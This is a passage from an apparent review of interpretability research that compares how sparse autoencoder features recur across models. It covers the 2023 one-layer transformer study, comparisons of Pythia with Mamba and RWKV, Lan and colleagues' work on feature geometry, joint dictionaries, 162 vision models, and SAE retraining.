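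Matched neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models, responding more often to code and mathematics and less often to general prose, although all the models had trained on the same mixture of text. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript so selectively that Dravid and colleagues could use it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that is high only when a method finds most of the right items and includes few wrong ones. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than random selection at 0.06, because it responded to web programming more broadly. This compares only one neuron of each kind, so it doesn't show how selective matched neurons usually are.

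## The first comparison of features with neurons, 2023

The studies of single neurons leave open whether some other unit would match better. Bricken and colleagues made the first direct comparison.

### Two transformers and two dictionaries

The two transformers, A and B, each have one attention block and one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. They differ only in the seed for their starting weights. Both were trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, which is a lot for such small models. Bricken and colleagues hoped that the long training would produce cleaner representations in superposition. They also expected a one-layer model to have fewer features than a larger one, so that a modest dictionary might cover them. The long training and the single layer probably both make features more likely to recur than they would be in an ordinary language model.

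They trained SAEs of several sizes on each transformer. The main comparison uses one SAE from each transformer, each with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. They gave the two SAEs the same settings but trained them on activations from different tokens, about 8 billion for each.

Of the 4,096 latents in A's dictionary, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, leaving 3,636. Excluding them favours the features slightly. If all 460 had counted as unmatched, the median would have dropped to the value now at the 44th percentile.

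Over 40,960,000 tokens, the remaining latents' best matches among B's latents had a median of 0.72. The same search with neurons gave a median of 0.46.

The paper has histograms of both sets of correlations, but its text gives no quartiles and no share of features above any threshold, so their spread around these medians is harder to determine. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), reprints the histograms with a caption that calls features "much more universal", but adds no numbers. The median implies that about 1,800 of A's latents have no counterpart in B with a correlation above 0.72. The highest correlation mentioned for any pair in the paper's text is 0.98.

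The paper does give figures for four features that Bricken and colleagues studied by hand. For each one, they wrote a simple rule that scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to the category, and correlated the feature with that too. (Base64 is a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.)

| Feature in A | Best match among B's features | Correlation with the rule | Most similar neuron in A |
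|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 | no figure given |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 | no figure given |
| Base64 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

All four match better than the median feature, but they are not a random sample, since Bricken and colleagues picked features that were easy to analyse. Each feature also agrees better with its counterpart in the other model than with the rule for its own category. The base64 rule, for example, also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which A has a separate feature. So the matched features seem to have more in common than the category they share.

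The last column suggests that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss a lot. The same neuron is the best match for both the Hebrew and Arabic features, and it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Activation, logit weights and attribution

Activation correlation, also called activation similarity, only measures when two features fire. Two features could fire on the same tokens and still push the models' predictions in different directions, so Bricken and colleagues also compared how the features affect those predictions.

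A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, the MLP's output goes almost directly into these scores, so the effect of a feature is approximately linear:

$$v_i = W_U\,L\,\pi\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ holds the MLP's output weights. The matrix $\pi$ subtracts the mean, $L$ approximates the rescaling before the final step, and $W_U$ turns the result into one number per vocabulary token, called the feature's logit weight for that token. A positive weight means the feature makes that token more likely. The logit weight similarity of two features is the correlation between their logit weights over the vocabulary.

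This measure often disagrees with activation similarity. The Arabic features of A and B have an activation correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. In both models the feature clearly raises the logits of tokens that make up Arabic characters, but those tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, and the weights on all the others look like noise. Bricken and colleagues attribute the noise to superposition, in which each feature shares neurons with many others and so also shifts the logits of unrelated tokens.

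A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that a feature in each model raises the same fraction $q$ of the vocabulary by an amount $w$, and that every token also gets independent noise with variance 1. The correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{q(1-q)w^2}{q(1-q)w^2 + 1}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 150 shared tokens and a $w$ of 10, the correlation is only 0.23, even though the two features agree completely on every token that stands out.

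With only one shared token, the signal nearly disappears. The formula gives 0.002, while the noise alone would typically move the correlation by about 0.004 in either direction, so the result could easily be negative. Something like this happened with the most extreme pair in the study. Both features fire mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Their activations correlate at 0.98 and their logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models. Other parts of the model may already have ruled out the remaining tokens, in which case it doesn't matter what this feature does to them. (Bricken's thesis labels the disagreement between these two measures a "similarity gap", which is not the gap between features and neurons.)

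A better test would remove each feature on each token and record how the prediction changes. Bricken and colleagues considered this too expensive and used an approximation. If $f_i(t_j)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t_j$, its attribution score there is

$$a_{ij} = f_i(t_j)\,v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

where $v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$ is the logit weight for the token that actually comes next. The score is large when the feature is active and helps to predict the right token. Attribution similarity is the correlation between two features' scores over a random sample of text. For the "pone" pair, nearly all the scores involve the weight on the full stop, so the noise on the other 49,999 tokens of the imaginary vocabulary hardly enters.

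Attribution similarity agreed closely with activation similarity, although the text doesn't give a coefficient. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation is a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity, at least in one-layer models. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it looks because activation is a factor in the attribution score. A feature's score is zero wherever the feature is inactive, so two features that fire on the same tokens already have matching scores on most tokens. The test could still have failed if the features had opposite effects on the tokens that follow. The result is therefore informative, since the SAEs were trained only on the MLP activations and not on the models' outputs.

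### What the difference between the medians measures

The comparison applied the same procedure to neurons and latents, but the two sets of units differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible partners in B | 512 | up to 4,096 |
| Average share of zero activations on random text | 54% | 88% |
| What differs between A and B | transformer seed | transformer seed, SAE seed, SAE training tokens |
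| Median best correlation | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a close match by chance. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. This is 3.53 for 512 candidates and 4.08 for 4,096, so the larger pool raises the chance level by about 15%.

For pure noise, that is 15% of a very small correlation. The correlation between two unrelated units over $N$ independent tokens has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1/6,400 for the 41 million tokens here. The best of 4,096 chance matches would then be about 0.0006. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if these tokens were equivalent to only 41,000 independent ones, the best chance match would be around 0.02.

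The more realistic worry is that units in a language model are never completely unrelated. Many respond to code or to the beginning of a sentence, so any unit has weak but real correlations with many units that have a different function, and the highest of these correlations tends to be higher in a larger pool. If the whole neuron median grew by the same 15%, which is a generous allowance, it would rise from 0.46 to 0.53. To reach 0.72 at this rate, each neuron would need about 4.3 million candidates. This is not a strict bound, because the real correlations may not follow a normal distribution, but it makes pool size an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

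Matching dictionaries of 512 latents would be a more direct check, because features and neurons would then have the same number of candidates. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of this size on A and used it elsewhere in the paper, but they do not report matching two such dictionaries.

Sparsity is harder to think about. Imagine units that are simply on or off. If both units in a pair are on for a share $p$ of tokens, and $s$ is the share of one unit's active tokens on which the other is also on, their correlation is

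$$\rho = \frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

For neurons, $p$ is about 0.46, and a correlation of 0.46 corresponds to an $s$ of 0.71. For latents, $p$ is about 0.12, and a correlation of 0.72 corresponds to an $s$ of 0.75. So a typical neuron and a typical latent might coincide with their counterparts on nearly the same share of their active tokens. The difference is that two unrelated neurons would coincide on 46% by accident, and two unrelated latents on only 12%. (The figure for latents may be far lower. Elsewhere in the paper, Bricken and colleagues put typical latents at between one token in a thousand and one in a million.)

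These numbers are only a rough guide because real activations vary in strength. They suggest that the advantage of features comes more from how rarely unrelated features fire together than from how often matched ones do. This helps anyone who wants to identify a unit by its behaviour, so it should count towards the correlation. It also means that each median should be compared with its own chance level, but nobody had measured those levels.

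Gurnee and colleagues later used rotated layers as such a baseline for neurons. An equivalent for features would be a dictionary of random directions, with thresholds set so that each direction fires as often as a real latent. Bricken and colleagues report neither baseline, so their gap of 0.26 is a difference between two raw correlations.

Another missing control concerns the text itself. Some latents fire on only one particular token. Such a latent would have a near-perfect counterpart in any SAE that also had a latent for that token, whatever the transformer had learned. Bricken and colleagues came close to testing this by shuffling the entries in each of A's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of its weights. The SAE had many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "file",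 along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX.

They used this scrambled model to study how easy the latents are to explain. When a language model wrote explanations of latents and then predicted activations from them, the scrambled model's latents had a higher median score than A's, because a latent for a single token is easy to describe. Single-token latents could also raise the matching scores. If two scrambled models had produced a median of, say, 0.6, most of the 0.72 would come from the text of the Pile rather than from what the models learned. The paper doesn't include this comparison. The agreement in attribution is some evidence against this explanation, since it depends on how the trained models use their features.

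Finally, both the transformer and the SAE changed between A and B. Training a second SAE on A and matching it with the first would separate their effects, by showing how well latents recur when the model stays the same. Without that figure, we can't tell how far 0.72 falls below the best possible score. In later work, retraining the SAE changed the latents most when the dictionary was wide. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the latents' directions in SAEs retrained with new seeds, and finds a match for 91.8% of them at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768 (the widest SAEs also had twice as many latents active at a time). These SAEs were trained on a different model and matched by a different criterion, so the percentages can't be used to correct the 2023 result. But they make it likely that some of A's poorly matched latents would also have been poorly matched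 in a second SAE on A.

Most of these problems don't obviously favour the features, and the variation between SAEs should work against them. Only the larger pool and the single-token latents clearly favour the features, and the effect of the pool looks small. It is fairly safe to conclude that features recurred more than neurons in these two models, but the exact size of the gap is much less reliable.

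### Feature splitting and the poorly matched features

A latent may match poorly because the transformers differ, or only because their SAEs divided the activations into latents differently. The second explanation is plausible because SAEs of different sizes divide even a single model's activations differently.

A latent in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. With 512 latents, A's dictionary has one latent that fires on all base64 text. With 4,096, it has three. One prefers letters and another prefers digits. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it fires on base64 text that can be decoded into readable characters. Together, the three seem to cover everything the single latent did. With 16,384 latents, the dictionary has many more for base64.

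The split between letters and digits makes sense because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single digit can't be another digit, so the digit latent gives digits much lower logit weights.

Other splits are extremely fine. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words like "denominator" and "theorem". A dictionary of 16,384 latents has a version for machine-learning text that raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". As the dictionary grows, some latents merge while others divide, so they don't form a neat tree.

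Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would find, and that these form clusters of similar features with similar directions. A small dictionary would have too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it would cover each cluster with one or a few broader latents. If they are right, a small dictionary would still give a usable summary, so it matters less that nobody knows the correct number of features.

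For matching, though, splitting matters a great deal. Suppose that a latent in A fires on all base64 text, and that B's dictionary divides the same text among several latents. If a latent in B covers a share $q$ of A's tokens and nothing else, and all of them fire rarely and at a constant strength, the correlation is

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{q}$$

If one dictionary has a single feature for base64 text and the other splits it into two equal parts, the correlation between the whole feature and either part is 0.71. With three equal parts, it is 0.58. If both dictionaries split the text in half, but in unrelated ways, the correlation is only 0.50, the same as for the neurons in the example with four features in two neurons. In each case, the two transformers could represent base64 in exactly the same way.

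The first of these values is close to the median of 0.72. But noise or small differences in activation strength would also lower the correlation, so the typical latent in A doesn't necessarily cover twice as much as its partner in B. A best match of 0.72 is compatible with identical features in the two transformers, and also with features that differ somewhat.

To distinguish these explanations, one could check whether several latents in B jointly reproduce a poorly matched latent in A, as the three base64 latents seem to do for the single one in the smaller dictionary. One could also look for that latent's partner in B's larger and smaller dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues did neither for the poorly matched features, so the study doesn't show how many of them each explanation accounts for.

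### From recurring features to real ones

The main evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* for preferring features to neurons is that people can understand them. One author scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale up to 14. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he couldn't guess what the neuron responded to. Largely on this basis, Bricken and colleagues describe features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons".

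Recurrence supports a different claim, that features are "real", or at least reproducible. The modest argument is that a feature found in two separate models is not a one-off accident of fitting an SAE. Even if the fitting process produces the feature, it does so consistently, so researchers can treat the feature as a reliable unit. A more ambitious argument is that recurrence would be expected if models literally stored a finite set of features in superposition, and surprising otherwise. Bricken and colleagues officially stay neutral on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they say their results suggest that features exist beyond individual models.

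Logan Smith had already used recurrence as a check in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing the decoder vectors of separately trained SAEs by cosine similarity. Retraining the transformer as well makes the check much harder to pass, because a feature then has to reappear in a different activation space.

The modest version seems right. The ambitious one is weaker because A and B learned from the same text, and their SAEs had the same design and the same L1 penalty. Any distortion caused by these shared choices would recur just as real features would. Bricken and colleagues discuss a possible case. A model could represent "the in a physics text" by combining a feature for "the" with a feature for physics, but the L1 penalty favours having fewer latents active, so it might push the SAE to merge the two into one latent. They suspect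 that the model really has some of these combined features, because a dedicated feature allows sharper predictions than adding up two general ones. But if the penalty produced them instead, both SAEs would contain the same artificial features and would still match very closely.

The rarely active latents are a more concrete warning. Bricken and colleagues consider them an artifact of SAE training. They also published a comment by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had replicated the core of their work on another one-layer model. More than half of the latents in his SAE were rarely active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it reflected something real about the model, though he could not work out what it represented. When he trained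 an SAE that had to avoid this direction, another group of rare latents formed that shared a new one.

A follow-up note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for this research, treats these latents mainly as a nuisance, because in very wide SAEs they take up most of the dictionary. So here is something that recurs reliably, and that one researcher counted as real for that reason, while the people who first described it thought that their training method had produced it. Both could be partly right, if the method reacts in a consistent way to something in the model's activations. Recurrence alone can't settle it. (Later work raises broader objections to calling features real.)

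### Similar features in earlier studies

Bricken and colleagues call the match between A and B the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for, since the two models have the same design and training data. To look for signs of a stronger kind, they compared their features with those that other researchers had reported.

Some of the closest parallels are neurons that earlier work at Anthropic found in models using SoLU, an activation function meant to give each neuron a single meaning. These neurons responded to base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals, and the 512-latent dictionary for A has a latent for each. This fits the idea that a feature can have its own neuron in one network and be spread over many in another. A base64 feature recurred so consistently that the team began to use it for debugging, because a new dictionary without one probably meant that something had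 gone wrong.

They also found counterparts to features that Smith had extracted from a residual stream, including detectors for German and title case. They found counterparts to a French feature and a "prime factors" feature from Gurnee's earlier work with linear probes as well. Features for Australia, Canada, Africa and the Israel-Palestine region resemble neurons in a model trained on images and text.

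The resemblance has limits. The model of images and text has neurons for particular people, while the features for people in A are much narrower, such as one that responds to a name and predicts the words that usually follow it. A also has no clear counterpart to that model's neurons for emotions. Some differences are to be expected from a one-layer language model.

This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between A and B. The different models never processed the same text, so the evidence consists of similar descriptions rather than correlations. As the "tongue" units in the vision models showed, a description that seems obvious can be wrong. The examples also come from several dictionaries of different sizes, which contain so many latents that we would expect to find one for Australia. A fairer test would start with a complete list of features from an earlier study and count how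 many have a counterpart.

The study's small scale is another limitation. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model far larger than A or B. The 2023 comparison doesn't show whether features would recur in models like Sonnet. Logit weights and attribution scores would also be less useful in such models, which have many layers, because later layers can transform a feature's effect before it reaches the output.

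## Features compared across architectures and model sizes, 2024 to 2026

The two transformers in the 2023 comparison had the same design and the same training data. Later studies compared models that also differed in architecture, size or data. One of these studies also measured a chance level for features and the score after retraining only the SAE, which the 2023 comparison had not done.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

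Mamba is a family of language models without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. A Mamba model instead keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it with every token. *Towards Universality* compares Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have a 768-dimensional residual stream, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12.

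The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they searched the roughly 590,000 latents across all Mamba layers for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. As baselines, they repeated the search with Mamba's latents replaced by those of a second Pythia model, trained from another seed, and then by those of a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia model. The table gives the average best correlation in each case.

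| Setting | Mamba | Retrained Pythia | Same Pythia, retrained SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| SAEs twice as wide | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Different text (OpenWebText) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, retraining the SAEs alone lowers the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model as well costs another 0.081, and switching to Mamba only 0.044 more. These losses needn't add up so neatly for individual features, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference between two models is really a difference between their SAEs. (The 0.725 for a retrained model is very close to the 0.72 of 2023, but it is a mean over twelve layers of a residual stream, and the older figure is a median for one MLP layer.)

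Individual latents varied widely around the averages. Over 55% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than 25% had one above 0.95.

To find the chance level, the researchers replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of latents and were equally sparse. The average best match in these random dictionaries was almost always below 0.196. They also matched Pythia's MLP neurons with the outputs of Mamba's nonlinearities. The average was 0.291, against a chance level of 0.078, and fewer than 15% of neurons had a match above 0.4.

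The raw gap between features and neurons is 0.39. Features are at least 0.485 above their chance level and neurons are 0.213 above theirs, so the gap is still at least 0.27 after correcting for chance. Differences in sparsity and in the number of candidates therefore don't explain the advantage of features here.

The neuron comparison is not quite fair because, as the paper notes, Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. Comparing neurons between the two Pythia models would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report that result. The features also come from the residual stream, where the same feature can appear in the SAEs of several neighbouring layers, which gives each Pythia latent several good candidate matches in Mamba. The random dictionaries don't reproduce this advantage.

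The share of neurons that match falls as models grow, but features matched better at 2.8 billion parameters than in the small models. Part of the improvement probably comes from more reproducible SAEs, since the score for retraining only the SAEs also rose, from 0.806 to 0.878. But the gap between that score and the Mamba score shrank from 0.125 to 0.086. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only one larger pair of models and includes no neuron comparison.

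Matches were weaker for a third architecture, RWKV, which combines elements of transformers and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks also process text with a running state. Pythia's latents had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, but RWKV's latents had only 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. The paper describes the results across architectures as consistent, but 0.49 is well below 0.68. RWKV may have more features of its own, or its SAEs may be worse.

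The direction of comparison also matters for Mamba, whose latents had better matches in Pythia (0.74) than Pythia's did in Mamba (0.68). The researchers attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which tend to be in the early layers. Mamba's first seven layers match mostly with Pythia's first three. Otherwise, matched features are at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia usually matches one around layer 10 of Mamba.

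### Simple features match best

The researchers inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with correlations close to 1 are mostly latents for individual tokens, such as a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features usually correlate at between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, two latents for the phrase "more or less" correlate at 0.83, while two latents for books and other works correlate at only 0.355. Such latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Below about 0.2, most latents have no recognisable meaning.

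Ratings by GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but they agreed only loosely with human ratings, with an $R^2$ of 0.29 for complexity (over 64 features) and 0.17 for consistency (over 32).

This makes the control for single-token latents that was missing in 2023 more important, since such latents probably make up much of the 25% above 0.95. *Towards Universality* uses random dictionaries, which can't test this because a random direction seldom isolates a single token. Comparing SAEs trained on two untrained models could test it, but the paper doesn't do this.

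A low score might mean that Mamba lacks a feature, but it might also mean only that the feature is complex. To remove the effect of complexity, the researchers subtracted each latent's best correlation in the retrained Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. A latent with 0.60 in Mamba and 0.65 in the other Pythia has a difference of −0.05, which is the estimated effect of changing the architecture. The difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of latents, and less than 0.05 from zero for over 60%.

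The paper concludes that this 60% of features are consistently present in both architectures. That goes too far, because a latent that scores 0.15 in both models also has a difference of zero, and it recurs in neither. The subtraction shows only that the architecture makes little difference to how well most features match. The researchers also couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture, because they couldn't tell a missing feature from one that was present but complex.

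Even matching features may arise in different ways. Transformers and Mamba can both complete a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". In transformers, one attention head passes on information about the previous token, and another uses it to find what followed A last time. In Mamba, a short convolution over neighbouring tokens combines A and B and writes them into the state of layer 17. Replacing that state with one from a different sequence lowered the score for B by about 8 to 10. Mamba writes the information one token late, at the token after B, and the researchers don't know why.

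### The same features or similarly arranged features

Models can also be compared by how their features relate to one another, since two models can have the same features but arrange them differently. Suppose two models both have latents for Monday, Tuesday and Arabic script, and each latent fires on exactly the same tokens as its counterpart in the other model. In one model, the decoder vectors for Monday and Tuesday are close together and the vector for Arabic script is far from both. In the other, all three are equally far apart.

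Two models' decoder vectors can also have the same geometry when their individual latents match only partly. Suppose one model has a latent for each calendar month, and the other has latents that run from the middle of one month to the middle of the next. Each latent shares only half of its dates with its best match, so the correlation is about 0.5, but both models could still arrange their twelve decoder vectors in the same ring.

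Lan and colleagues tested for similar arrangement in pairs of transformers. After pairing latents by activation correlation, they applied two measures to the decoder vectors. The simpler one, representational similarity analysis (RSA), starts with the distances between decoder vectors within each model,

$$D^A_{ij} = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert, \qquad D^B_{ij} = \lVert b_i - b_j \rVert$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the decoder vectors of pair $i$. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if latents that are close together in model A have partners that are close together in model B. The other measure is SVCCA, which usually compares activations but here compares decoder vectors. Because it fits a linear map to each model, it can give a high score even when the distances differ.

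The results depend heavily on the measure. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 and RSA only 0.195. When Lan and colleagues randomly shuffled the feature pairs, the scores fell to 0.009 and 0.0004. The features are clearly arranged in related ways in the two models, but the distances between them agree only weakly. The middle layers of two models usually resembled each other most, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other model.

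These scores cover only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a latent responded strongly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They also removed pairs whose latents had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 4,796 of the 32,768 possible pairs remained.

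Removing punctuation is partly justified. A latent that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one that fires on the mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food, so a match based on exclamation marks could be misleading. In a test with two SAEs on the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect. The filter seems to remove bad matches specifically, but high scores then come from a favourable selection of features. Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar.

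They also looked at groups of features with related meanings, which they found with keyword lists. The control shuffled the feature pairings within each group, so it tests whether paired features have corresponding neighbours in the two models, not just whether both models have a region for, say, countries. The table gives SVCCA scores for layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.

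| Group | Pythia pairs | Matched | Shuffled | Gemma pairs | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these results are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma. RSA again gave lower scores for the Pythia groups, such as 0.46 for emotions and 0.10 for countries, although the names of months reached 0.76. The labels also describe the groups only loosely. For example, the most common keywords among the Pythia-70m latents in the emotions group were "pain" and "free".

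Lan and colleagues paired latents from the Pythia models using only 30,000 tokens, which is fewer than the number of latents in each SAE. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times. If two such latents shared one of those tokens by chance, they would correlate at about 0.33 even if they were otherwise unrelated. A repeat with 90,000 tokens gave similar results, so the broad pattern probably holds, but many of the individual pairs may be wrong. Wrong pairs should mostly lower the geometric scores, so low scores are less trustworthy than high ones.

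SAE quality also affects these scores. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70m, using only 100 million tokens. SVCCA scores between the two SAEs on the same layer averaged 0.376, even though the underlying model was identical. The cross-model score of 0.30 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well two SAEs trained on either model would agree.

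Lan and colleagues describe their results as evidence for weak universality, in which models share general principles but implement them differently. However, high activation correlations and similar feature arrangements don't always occur together. Some sets of feature pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

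Both studies trained separate SAEs and then looked for matches. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) introduced the universal sparse autoencoder, which avoids this search. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training a single SAE on a small set of existing models to find directions that they share.

A joint dictionary of this kind uses the same latents for every model, so nobody has to match thousands of features afterwards. But its latents are weaker evidence of recurrence than matches between separate SAEs, because joint training builds in a correspondence that separate training could fail to produce.

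A simple case shows why. Take one shared latent with activation $z$, and let $x_B$ be model B's activation vector, measured from its mean. The decoder vector that best reconstructs $x_B$ from this latent alone is

$$d_B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,x_B]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

This vector is non-zero whenever any coordinate of $x_B$ is correlated with $z$. Suppose $z$ fires on Arabic text because model A has a feature for it, while model B has only a general feature for non-English text. B's activations still shift on Arabic text, so the latent gets a decoder vector in B and appears to be shared. In a full dictionary, other latents can also account for the same shift, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

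One could test a joint latent by checking whether it substantially reduces reconstruction error in every model, and whether separately trained SAEs also find it. If they do, the joint dictionary is a useful index of features that recur even without joint training.

Joint training can also cause the opposite error. A crosscoder is another kind of dictionary that researchers train on more than one model, often to find out how the models differ. *Towards Universality* warns that a crosscoder may list one concept as two separate features if the models respond most strongly to different examples.

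### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner and colleagues compared far more models than any of the SAE studies, and did so without joint training. Their 162 vision models included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, with many kinds of training task and data. The units of comparison were neither neurons nor SAE latents. For each model, they measured how similarly its penultimate layer represented every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects. They then approximated the resulting similarity matrix $S_m$ with a small number of dimensions,

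$$S_m \approx W_m W_m^{\top}, \qquad W_m \ge 0$$

Each of the 50 columns of $W_m$ is a dimension, a list of how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for photographs of animals, and another for photographs of red objects. The photographs are the same for all models, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly, even if the layers differ in size.

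Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and defined the universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ as its average agreement with its partners,

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \ne m} \cos^2\!\left(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $\pi(k)$ is the partner in model $m'$. Two lists of non-negative numbers always have some overlap, so they also shuffled the photographs in one of the two models and corrected for the agreement that remained. After the correction, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recurrence.

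The scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54, and the median score for a whole model was 0.22. These scores look lower than correlations because they use squared cosines, so a cosine of 0.7 contributes only 0.49. Repeated runs of the method on the same model gave a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimension, at 0.54, reached only 64% of what was achievable.

Several checks suggest that this result doesn't depend on the particular photographs or models. The models ranked similarly when Mahner and colleagues used a different set of photographs (a rank correlation of 0.81) and when they removed whole model families (0.83). Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted its score. Among 64 models with the same training task and data, architecture had no significant effect.

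The training task mattered in one group of networks with the same design and data, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Some of the other comparisons found no significant effect, but they involved only nine to twelve models, so the factors they tested may still matter.

People who looked at the photographs could not describe 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, 80% of which involved an object or concept. This seems to contradict the language-model result, in which the simplest features matched best. But that result concerned 24,576 narrow latents rather than 50 broad dimensions. The photographs also came from 1,854 object categories with twelve examples each, so a dimension that follows categories had a good chance of standing out.

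Some agreement between networks does not come from learning. All the models receive the same photographs, and even a network with random weights passes on some information about brightness, colour and layout. Networks with similar architectures may also transform this information in similar ways before any training. Mahner and colleagues therefore also scored raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks. All three scored near zero, so pixel content and architecture alone do not explain what the trained models share.

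However, the score depends on which models are compared, and nearly all of the 162 were trained. A low score for an untrained network means that it has little in common with trained networks, but untrained networks could still resemble one another. If trained networks averaged 0.2 among themselves and untrained networks did too, the 0.2 alone would not be evidence of learning. The two groups would differ in what their members had in common, and only a comparison between trained and untrained networks would show this.

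The same limit applies to a control by Lan and colleagues, who compared SAEs on Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy with randomised weights. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This result is less striking because the SAEs for this test had little training. Even when they compared SAEs with this little training to better-trained ones on the same unrandomised model, only about 4.6% of pairs survived. More importantly, they didn't compare two randomised models with each other.

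## Retraining the autoencoder on the same model, 2025

In *Towards Universality*, retraining only the SAEs on Pythia-160M gave an average best correlation of 0.806, where 1 would be a perfect match. That paper used the result as a baseline for comparing different models, while Paulo and Belrose made SAE retraining their main subject. Many researchers had hoped that SAEs would eventually list all the features in a model, which might let people check, for example, that it will never lie. Such a list makes sense only if a network has a single correct decomposition into features and SAEs can find it. If so, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should learn the same latents.

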